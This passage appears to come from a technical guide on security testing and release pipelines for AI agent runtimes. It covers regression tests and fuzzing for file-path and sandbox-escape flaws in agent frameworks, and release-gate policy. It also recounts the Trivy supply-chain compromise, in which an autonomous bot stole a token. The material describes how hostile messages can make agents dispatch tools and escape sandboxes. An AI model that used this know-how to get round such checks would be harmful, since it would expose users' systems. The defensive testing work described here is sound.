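Version 4.6.32 may not be a complete fix either. Garware mentions another PraisonAI function with the same weakness, already public but unfixed, and did not test it. The last row of the table therefore covers only the two paths tested and does not establish that the invariant holds in general.

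### Five more fixes and an inferred version

Garware also tested the versions before and after five other fixes in three agent frameworks. Each test used a variant of the reported input on the same path, so none checked for a second path as the PraisonAI test did.

| Framework and component | Invariant | Violation in | No violation observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Reads and writes stay in the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
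| Langroid, data expressions | Expressions cannot reach dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, tool dispatch | Only an authorized sender can trigger a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Reads stay in the base folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer | Writes stay in the target folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

The test of data expressions used the optional trusted mode named in the advisory. Garware also found violations in that mode in older Langroid versions, after two earlier fixes, but did not count them as incomplete fixes. Those fixes had repaired the default mode, and at the time nobody had promised that the trusted mode was safe. Whether a fix is incomplete therefore depends on which invariant the developers meant to enforce.

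The CrewAI case shows how a guess can enter a vulnerability database. The CVE record for its file writer, CVE-2026-37007, links to the code change but gives no fixed version. Other databases list an inferred range of affected versions that ends at 1.10.2rc1, a pre-release, which implies that every later version is safe. Garware found that 1.11.0, a later stable release, still let a file name lead outside the target folder. Of the releases tested, 1.11.1 was the first to check for this.

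A scanner that relied on the inferred range would not have flagged 1.11.0. Garware did not test every pre-release between the two, so an earlier one may already contain the fix. As of November, Garware had not notified CrewAI's maintainers or the database's operators.

An attempt to test a LlamaIndex fix was less conclusive. The function named in the advisory was identical in the last affected version and the first fixed one. The fix may be missing, or the developers may have repaired the code that calls the function. Garware left the case out.

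The study demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about how common such gaps are. It has only one case in which the original attack failed and a sibling path succeeded, and Garware chose the frameworks because they had suitable flaws. Garware had also reported one of the Langroid vulnerabilities. One person ran all the tests, with help from AI, and nobody has reproduced them independently. The three file-access tests ran only on Windows, where paths and links behave differently than on Linux.

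### Direct calls and the real entry point

The PraisonAI tests call the loading functions directly. These tests are fast and show which function failed, but they do not show whether an attacker's input can reach those functions. For two of the Langroid flaws, Garware also sent a hostile message through the framework's normal handler, which parsed it and dispatched the tool. The verdicts were the same as with direct calls.

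Tests that call a function directly can also miss a regression. If a developer changes the dispatcher so that it calls a new function without the check, a test of the old function will keep passing. hinotoi-agent's *Regression tests should follow the real exploit path* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem in the agent program OpenHarness. A remote chat message had been able to reach a command that starts a shell. The test sends a message through the real gateway and command list instead of a simplified copy. It then checks that the gateway refuses the request, no session started and no marker file exists.

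A test through the real entry point can also mislead, because an earlier layer may stop the attack before it reaches the repaired code. For example, the tool policy in the test configuration might deny the note tool. The test would then not show whether the repair protects an installation with a different policy. A positive control sent through the same entry point would also fail, which would expose the problem. A sensible test suite has many direct tests for input variants and at least one test through the entry point for each path.

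These tests work best without the model. A model may refuse a hostile instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so the result is weak evidence of whether the permission check works. The test can instead supply the tool call that a manipulated model would write, which the runtime must block every time. Separate tests can measure how often the model produces such calls.

### Fuzzing

A hand-written test suite contains only the cases its developers thought of. Fuzzing can cover other cases by automatically testing software with large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer for `createNote` might combine folder names, dots, separators and links in thousands of ways and run the tool with each combination.

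Traditional fuzzers mainly detect crashes, but writing a file to the wrong place doesn't cause one. The fuzzer therefore needs to detect a broken invariant, for example by comparing everything outside the workspace before and after each call. It should run in a disposable container, because a successful attack writes a file outside the workspace.

A fuzzer can test a command allowlist by comparing how the permission check and the shell interpret the same command. It passes each generated command to the check and also runs it in the shell, with every permitted program replaced by a harmless one that records its arguments. It then compares the recorded arguments with those the check approved. This might have found the OpenClaw flaws caused by shell expansion. It would have missed the abbreviated option, because the check and the program received the same text, but only the program treated the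 abbreviation as the full option. To find that kind of flaw, the fuzzer has to run the real program and detect new files and processes.

How much fuzzing is enough depends on how rare the harmful inputs are. If one in 10,000 generated inputs breaks the invariant, the chance of finding at least one in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 50,000 runs, the chance of finding the flaw rises to more than 99%. But if the generator never produces links, no number of runs will find a flaw that needs one. Attackers also choose inputs deliberately, so many runs without a violation don't mean an attack is unlikely.

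When fuzzing finds a violation, the maintainers should reduce the input to its simplest form and add it to the permanent suite, because a later run may not generate it again.

### Broken and flaky tests

A security test can break without anyone noticing, because the expected result is usually that nothing happens. Garware checked for this by running the PraisonAI test under 14 scenarios. Two were normal runs on vulnerable and repaired code, and both gave the correct verdict. Ten others had a fault, such as a failed control, a missing function, a wrong package version or a crashed process, and all ten came out as inconclusive.

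In the other two scenarios, a marker file remained from an earlier run. Each run writes a new random token into its marker, so the test ignored the old file and again gave the correct verdicts. By contrast, in an experiment with Agno that used a fixed marker name, an old file produced a false violation.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Causes include leftover files and state shared within a process, such as a module that Python has already loaded or a setting that an earlier test switched on. Garware runs each measurement in its own process to avoid sharing state. Network access and short time limits are other common causes, and a local stand-in for an outside service removes some of them.

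Many pipelines repeat a failed test and accept the result if it passes the second time. That can hide real flaws, especially those that depend on timing. Suppose a flaw lets an attack succeed in 10% of runs. A single run detects it 10% of the time, but if the pipeline allows one retry, both runs have to fail:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

A better rule based on the three verdicts would let the pipeline repeat an inconclusive run but let a single violation stand until someone explains it. Developers also shouldn't switch off a flaky security test without replacing it, because the flaw it tests for could return unnoticed.

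### A large test suite and three escapes

Enclave is a JavaScript sandbox for code written by agents, and its core package is enclave-vm. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22686 Detail*, the sandbox had a critical flaw before version 2.7.0. When a tool call failed, the sandboxed code received an error object from the host program that still had links to the host's functions. Hostile code could use those links to escape the sandbox. GCVE's *GHSA-7qm7-455j-5p63* (2026) recommends creating a new error object inside the sandbox so that no host objects cross the boundary.

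The README for version 2.7.0, reproduced in Socket's *enclave-vm*, advertises more than 1,900 security tests with a 100% pass rate and more than 150 blocked attack methods. Researchers nevertheless found two more escapes within weeks. OSV's *CVE-2026-25533* explains that the protection of error objects had not covered a quirk of the Node.js module on which the sandbox relies, which the developers fixed in version 2.10.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-27597* describes the other escape, which has the maximum severity score of 10 and was fixed in version 2.11.1.

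The tests may well have prevented old flaws from returning. An outsider still learns little from a 100% pass rate, because developers normally fix or remove any failing test before a release. An outsider would learn more from knowing which invariants the tests cover and which routes across the boundary they try. For this sandbox, one invariant would be that sandboxed code never receives a host object. Its tests would examine everything that can cross the boundary, including return values, errors, and errors raised while the sandbox handles another error.

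### When to publish a test

A regression test for a security flaw also shows attackers how to exploit older versions. In an open-source project, the fix already reveals much of this. Qi and colleagues note that the first XFS patch could have given attackers clues during the 18 days it was public and incomplete. A test helps attackers more than the fix does because it contains a working input and the steps to deliver it.

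Maintainers can reduce the risk by keeping the fix and its tests in a private copy of the repository until the release and the advisory are ready. OpenClaw's maintainers prepared some advisories in advance, including the planned release number, so that they could publish each one as soon as the package was available. If many users update slowly, maintainers can also publish the fix with its positive controls and add the attack cases a few weeks later. In the meantime, they have to run the full suite privately, or a later change could undo the fix unnoticed.

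Harmless probes also help, because a test can prove that code ran just by writing a marker file, without stealing data or opening a connection. Someone could still adapt the test for an attack, but they would have to add the harmful part themselves.

Developers often keep failing tests for unrepaired flaws in the public suite and mark them as expected failures. For a security flaw, doing so would reveal a working attack before a fix exists. The test in which a link replaces a folder during `createNote` therefore belongs in a private suite until the maintainers fix the flaw. Garware was stricter with the remaining PraisonAI function and wrote no probe for it, even though the flaw was already public.

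Keeping tests private forever also has drawbacks. Companies that maintain their own copy of a runtime need the tests to check that they have transferred a fix correctly, and outside researchers need them to look for cases the maintainers missed. Once most users have had time to update, the benefits of publishing a test probably outweigh the help it gives attackers.

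## Combining the checks in one release pipeline

A release pipeline is the series of automated steps between a developer's proposed change and the version that users install. Many projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which runs the steps defined in workflow files on temporary virtual machines. Any step can serve as a gate that blocks the merge or release after a failed test or a serious finding.

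### When each check runs

Regression tests and CodeQL queries depend mainly on the code, so they have to run on every code change. Image scanners and govulncheck also depend on vulnerability databases. A new advisory can make their results out of date, so maintainers have to rerun them even when the code stays the same.

| Moment | Checks | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Govulncheck on the source code, narrow CodeQL queries, regression tests | Findings and test results for one commit |
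| Image build | Image scan, govulncheck on the compiled program | The image, its hash, its SBOM and the findings |
| Before release | Tests of the running image with default settings | A signed image and, if needed, a VEX file |
| Every night | Rescan of supported releases, fuzzing, broad CodeQL queries | New findings for triage |

A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review before merging it. Checks at this stage should finish within minutes, because a developer is waiting for the result. In a public project anyone can open a pull request, so the checks should also run without credentials that a hostile change could steal.

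After the merge, the pipeline builds the image once and uses that image for every later step. If it rebuilt the image after testing, the new build could include a package version that nobody had tested. The nightly run covers what users have installed and also suits slow checks, such as global CodeQL queries.

### Findings, inventories and signatures

Most of these tools can write their findings in SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), a common JSON format. This is a shortened finding for an invented file tool:

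```json
{
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [{
    "tool": { "driver": { "name": "CodeQL" } },
    "invocations": [{ "executionSuccessful": true }],
    "results": [{
      "ruleId": "example/tool-path",
      "level": "error",
      "message": { "text": "A tool call controls this file path." },
      "locations": [{
        "physicalLocation": {
          "artifactLocation": { "uri": "tools/report.go" },
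          "region": { "startLine": 41 }
        }
      }],
      "partialFingerprints": { "primaryLocationLineHash": "39fa...94b0:1" }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The fingerprint helps a program recognize the same finding after lines added above it change its line number. The `executionSuccessful` field distinguishes a clean result from a scan that crashed.

If every tool writes its findings in SARIF, one step can read them all and apply a single policy. Govulncheck needs that step because its exit code does not reflect its findings when it outputs SARIF. The step should also fail if an expected file is missing. SARIF does not remove duplicates, so if Grype and govulncheck report the same flaw under different identifiers, the pipeline has to match them using the alias lists in the vulnerability databases.

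The build also produces the image's digest, a hash that changes if anyone alters the image. The pipeline stores the SBOM alongside that digest in the image registry, where the nightly job can find it.

Anyone who can write to the registry could replace both the image and the SBOM, but a signature makes this detectable. With the signing tool cosign, a build workflow can obtain a short-lived certificate that names the workflow and its repository, sign the digest, and record the signature and time in a public log. This avoids keeping a permanent signing key that an attacker could steal.

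The pipeline can sign statements about the digest in the same way, including the SBOM and the build provenance, which records the source commit and workflow that produced the image. Before starting the image, an operator can check that the expected workflow signed it and that the commit comes from the project's main branch. These checks establish where the image came from, but an image that passes them can still contain vulnerabilities.

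### Five faults in one runtime

Suppose an invented runtime has a dispatcher written in Go and a sandbox image with Debian 12 and Python. The dispatcher sends commands to a control server inside the sandbox. A planned release has five faults, and the three in libraries all have high severity scores:

- The sandbox image contains an outdated system library for decoding pictures. Debian has published a fixed version.
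- The dispatcher imports `example.com/table`, which has a vulnerable function that the dispatcher never calls.
- The `unpack` tool calls the vulnerable function `Extract` in `example.com/archive`.
- A new tool, `save_report`, does not check that its file path stays inside the workspace.
- The launch settings open the control server's port to other machines without requiring a key.

| Check | Picture library | Uncalled function | Called function | Missing path check | Open port |
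|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govulncheck | No | Reported, does not block | Yes | No | No |
| CodeQL with a query for tool calls | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scan of the sandbox image | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Scan of the dispatcher's image | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Existing regression tests | No | No | No | No | No |
| Test of the running release | No | No | No | No | Yes |

On the pull request, govulncheck finds a call path to `Extract`, and the developers update the library. Govulncheck reports `example.com/table` only at the package level, a finding that this pipeline records without blocking the merge.

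CodeQL reports `save_report` because the maintainers wrote a query that treats tool calls as untrusted. The standard queries might have missed it. The developers repair the tool with Go's `os.Root`, a type that opens the workspace folder and refuses any path or link that leads outside it. This also closes the gap between check and write that remained in the corrected `createNote`. They then add `save_report` to the path-confinement tests, which had passed only because they did not cover the new tool.

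The scan of the sandbox image finds the picture library, and a rebuild with current Debian packages fixes it. The scan of the dispatcher's image reports `example.com/table` as a high-severity finding, because the scanner checks only the version. The maintainers could publish a VEX statement saying that the dispatcher never calls the function. Updating the library is usually less work than reviewing that statement for every release.

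The two Go library flaws each appear in two checks, but the other three faults each appear in only one. If the CodeQL run failed and the pipeline ignored the failure, the code with the missing path check would reach users.

### From an open port to a permanent test

The pipeline finds the open port last, because the launch settings are in neither the image nor the dispatcher's code. Before the release, the pipeline starts the runtime with its default settings. It then uses a second machine on a closed test network to send the control server a harmless command without a key. The server runs the command, so the pipeline stops the release.

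The maintainers run the same test on earlier releases and find that the last two also fail. Users are already exposed, so the maintainers need to publish an advisory that classifies the fault as CWE-306 (missing authentication for a critical function). Operators can temporarily block the port with a firewall.

The first repair opens the port only to the local machine. The maintainers then look for sibling paths, which the OpenHands fix apparently missed. They find that a second launcher, for remote sandboxes, passes an empty key, which the server accepts as if authentication were off. They change the server to refuse to start without a real key, which protects every launcher, including any added later.

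The permanent test starts a sandbox through each launcher. As a positive control, a request with the correct key must succeed. Requests with a wrong key, an empty key or no key must fail, and starting a sandbox with no key configured must also fail. These cases run on every pull request. The two-machine version takes longer to set up, so it runs before each release. The maintainers also run the connection test every night on their own installations, where an operator may have changed the settings.

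### What should block a release

The simplest policy blocks any release with a high or critical finding. It is easy to explain and does not let old flaws pile up. It suits a new runtime with a small image, where the maintainers can reach zero findings and stay there.

In a larger runtime, such a gate may never open, because an image can have hundreds of findings, some of them without a fix to install. The gate can also delay an urgent repair for an unrelated reason. Suppose new severe advisories for an image's packages arrive at random, on average two a week, and a security fix takes one day to go through the pipeline. The chance that at least one arrives during that day is

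1 − e^(−2/7) ≈ 25%

Developers who meet this often enough will probably raise the threshold or switch the gate off.

The alternative is to record the current findings as a baseline and block only new ones. A project with hundreds of findings can then start using the gate immediately, and each developer is responsible only for what their own change adds. But an attacker can exploit an old flaw as easily as a new one, and unless someone is assigned to shrink the baseline, it becomes a permanent list of accepted vulnerabilities.

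A baseline also needs a careful definition of "new". If a scanner upgrade changes how packages are named, hundreds of old findings can look new. A newly published advisory creates a new finding for an unchanged library, but the pull request being checked did not cause it. The pipeline can avoid both problems by scanning the main branch and the proposed change with the same scanner and database, then comparing the results. The nightly scan handles new advisories separately, with deadlines based on exposure.

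Under either policy, some findings need an exception. A useful entry names the finding, the reason, the person responsible and an end date:

```yaml
- finding: CVE-2026-0000
  package: example-pdf
  image: sandbox
  reason: No fixed version yet; the PDF tool is off by default
  owner: sandbox-team
  expires: 2027-01-15
```

After 15 January the finding blocks releases again, as in Sambee's pipeline. The nightly job should warn the owner a week or two earlier, so that the exception does not expire during an emergency release.

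For most existing runtimes, a baseline with a few absolute rules seems the best choice. A failed regression test, an incomplete scan, a flaw that attackers are known to exploit, or a reachable flaw with an available fix should block a release regardless of its age. The baseline can cover the remaining findings while the maintainers work through them.

### Three published pipelines

Crush, a coding agent written in Go by the company Charm, has a public security workflow. In early 2026, the workflow ran CodeQL, Grype and govulncheck on every pull request, after every merge to the main branch, and nightly at 02:00 UTC. On pull requests, it also reviewed dependency changes and blocked those with critical vulnerabilities or licences outside an approved list.

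The workflow's gates block less than its list of tools suggests. Grype blocks only critical findings, and it scans the source folder, not an operating-system image. Govulncheck never fails because of a finding, since it is set to write SARIF. If the Grype scan fails, GitHub by default skips the later step that uploads its results, so a critical finding stops the job but never reaches GitHub's list of alerts by that route. Setting the upload step to always run would fix this.

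Outsiders can see whether each run passed, but GitHub shows the full list of alerts only to people with write access to the repository. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public workflow how many real flaws the tools have found in Crush.

IBM's ContextForge, a gateway between agents and tool servers, takes a much broader approach. Its *Security Policy* describes more than 40 security scans on every pull request, including CodeQL and Semgrep for code, Trivy and Grype for images, and separate tools for leaked credentials, launch files and workflow files. Developers run some of these checks before they commit code. One gate works like a baseline, since it requires tests to cover 95% of the lines a pull request changes but doesn't apply to older code.

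According to the policy, running the tools both locally and on GitHub "ensures no security issues slip through". The policy supports this with a description of the tools, but no counts of flaws found or missed. The claim is hard to believe, given how many OpenClaw advisories the standard Semgrep and CodeQL rules missed. Running the same tools twice gives faster feedback but doesn't help with flaws that neither tool can recognize.

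GitHub uses AI agents to check the code of its agent firewall, which restricts the network access of agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows. On 5 April 2026, the firewall's repository had 27 workflows that run an agent and 17 conventional ones. One agent reviews pull requests that touch security-critical files, and another reviews the whole project for threats every day. Three "secret diggers", based on Copilot, Claude and Codex, search for exposed credentials from inside the sandbox.

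Another agent audits this pipeline's workflows and posts its reports in the repository, so more is public about how the pipeline performs. The April audit found that the daily review was supposed to read results from a firewall escape test that did not exist. It also listed several workflows that were failing or doing nothing. Another audit, which counted 35 agent workflows, found that the secret diggers ran only when someone started them manually, so the daily review could be relying on old results.

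The second audit still gave the project's security automation five out of five. The score measures which workflows exist, and neither audit reports how many vulnerabilities the adversarial reviews have found. The specific gaps are more informative than the score, and easy to fix. For example, the audit estimates that putting the secret diggers on a schedule would take about 15 minutes.

### The Trivy compromise

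A scanner often runs with credentials for private registries or cloud accounts. In March 2026, attackers turned Trivy into a tool for stealing them.

The attack began in late February. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole an access token through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger. Houwing (2026) explains in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub added this trigger in 2020 to let maintainers automatically label and comment on pull requests from outsiders. The trigger gives the workflow access to secrets and a token that can change the repository, which is dangerous if the workflow also runs code from the pull request.

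Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to the maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as Aqua created them.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release and took over two actions, reusable steps that other projects include in their workflows. On 22 March they used separately stolen credentials to upload two malicious images to Docker Hub.

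| Component | What the attackers changed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Published a malicious release | About 3 hours |
| `trivy-action` | Redirected 76 of 77 version tags | About 12 hours |
| `setup-trivy` | Redirected all 7 version tags | About 4 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | Published malicious images | About 10 hours |

A version tag is a readable name for a commit, and people with write access can usually move it to another commit. Workflows that referred to the actions by tag started running the attackers' code even though their own files hadn't changed. The malicious code in `trivy-action` collected credentials from the build machine and then ran the normal scan. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that users saw the expected output and might not notice anything wrong.

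StepSecurity analysed 767 public repositories and confirmed compromised runs in 45 of them, about 6%. In five of those 45, the attackers' code had direct access to additional credentials, such as those for cloud accounts or image registries.

Users who had pinned an action to a safe commit by its full hash were protected unless that action then fetched malicious code. Commits of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 referred to `setup-trivy` without a pin, so a workflow pinned to one of them could still fetch a malicious copy of `setup-trivy`. A safe action could also download the malicious Trivy release if the workflow set `version: latest`.

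The attackers redirected every `trivy-action` tag except 0.35.0. The advisory credits GitHub's immutable releases, a feature that prevents changes to a release's files or tag. Aqua also suggests that the attackers left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code on which they based their versions, so replacing it might have drawn attention. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected tags too, perhaps because the attackers locked them after the change. The badge is evidence that a release will not change in future, but the release may already have been malicious when someone locked it.

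The incident also shows the limits of signatures. The attackers used Trivy's own release pipeline to build version 0.69.4, and the advisory lists a signature for that image among the malicious files. A check that accepted any signature from Aqua's GitHub workflows would probably have passed it. Checking the image's provenance might have caught it, because the malicious commit was never on Trivy's main branch. The two later images reached Docker Hub without passing through GitHub, so a signature check should have rejected them. To verify version 0.69.2, the advisory tells users to check both who signed it and that the signature predates the attack.

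In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologized on behalf of the maintainers and acknowledged that they had "failed to adequately protect" Trivy's supply chain. The maintainers replaced every credential, tightened access and changed the release process. They then resumed normal work gradually, starting with updates to the vulnerability database. This suggests those updates had stopped, so even users with a clean copy of Trivy may have missed new advisories for a time.

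### Protecting the pipeline

Commit hashes are hard to read and easy to forget, so projects often used tags despite the risk. In October, GitHub (2026) made workflow lock files generally available. A workflow can now refer to an action by its tag while a lock file records the exact commit to run, including the commits of any nested actions. This would cover the gap that exposed users of older `trivy-action` commits. In *Lock your GitHub Actions*, Van Kemenade (2026) converts a small workflow with one command that replaces two long hashes with version numbers and writes the lock file.

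Administrators can make workflows fail if they lack a lock file. Since August 2025, they can also make workflows fail if they use actions that aren't pinned to a full commit hash (GitHub, 2025). Neither rule covers programs that a step downloads by itself. For example, Crush's workflow pins every action to a commit but installs the latest version of govulncheck.

Pinning code also does not guarantee that it is safe, as GitHub (2026) acknowledged when it introduced lock files. A hash can even point to the wrong project, because GitHub makes commits from a fork (someone else's copy of a repository) available under the original repository's name. The attackers used such an "impostor commit" in Trivy's release workflow, where it looked like a commit from GitHub's checkout action. Reviewers need to confirm that a new hash belongs to an actual release.

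Waiting a few days before routine scanner updates would also help. None of the malicious Trivy versions was available for more than about 12 hours, so a three-day delay would have avoided them all. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, because they may matter more than the risk of a hijacked release.

Narrow permissions reduce what an attacker gains if malicious code runs anyway. Houwing recounts that GitHub's default workflow token could originally change almost everything in a repository. GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories, so older ones may still have the broad setting. The invented runtime could remove all permissions first and then give each job only what it needs:

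```yaml
permissions: {}

jobs:
  scan:        # runs the scanners and saves their SARIF files
    permissions:
      contents: read
  report:      # uploads the SARIF files
    permissions:
      security-events: write
  sign:        # signs the image that passed the tests
    permissions:
      id-token: write
      packages: write
```

The outline leaves out the steps. A compromised scanner in the first job could steal the source code or report a false clean result, but it could not sign or publish an image. This protection depends on keeping other credentials, such as cloud keys, out of the scanning job.

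GitHub Agentic Workflows separates its jobs in a similar way. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent's job has read-only permissions, and a second job without write access checks the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. Separate jobs, each with limited write access, make the changes only if this check passes. The second job uses a model, so a hostile document might mislead it too, but the job itself cannot change the repository.

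Caches can undermine this separation. According to Houwing, attackers used a pull request in December 2024 to plant malicious files in the build cache of Ultralytics, a computer vision library. The project's release workflow restored the cache and built two malicious releases. The attackers published two more with a token that nobody had revoked. A release build should therefore not use any cache that a pull request could have influenced, even though this makes the build slower.

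Maintainers can also scan workflow files. CodeQL supports them as a separate language, and Crush's workflow analyses them alongside its Go code. Typical faults include running a stranger's code with access to secrets and inserting a pull request's title into a shell command. GitHub's researchers described these well-known patterns in 2021, so a scan might well have found the fault that started the Trivy attack. Such faults persist in prominent projects. Davison (2026), in *GitHub Actions workflows house potential security issues*, reports that the security company Kaspersky found critical workflow misconfigurations in eight of the most-starred repositories.

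When GitHub Agentic Workflows converts a developer's description into a workflow, it pins actions and can run the workflow scanners actionlint, zizmor and poutine. Zizmor and poutine are additional programs in the pipeline, so they need the same pinning and narrow permissions as Trivy.

Some organizations restrict which actions their projects may use. A few Apache Software Foundation projects used Trivy's action. According to ASF Infrastructure's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), the foundation responded to the incident by disabling actions it had allowed because GitHub had verified their creators. Verification had confirmed only that the actions belonged to Aqua, which was still true while attackers controlled the tags.
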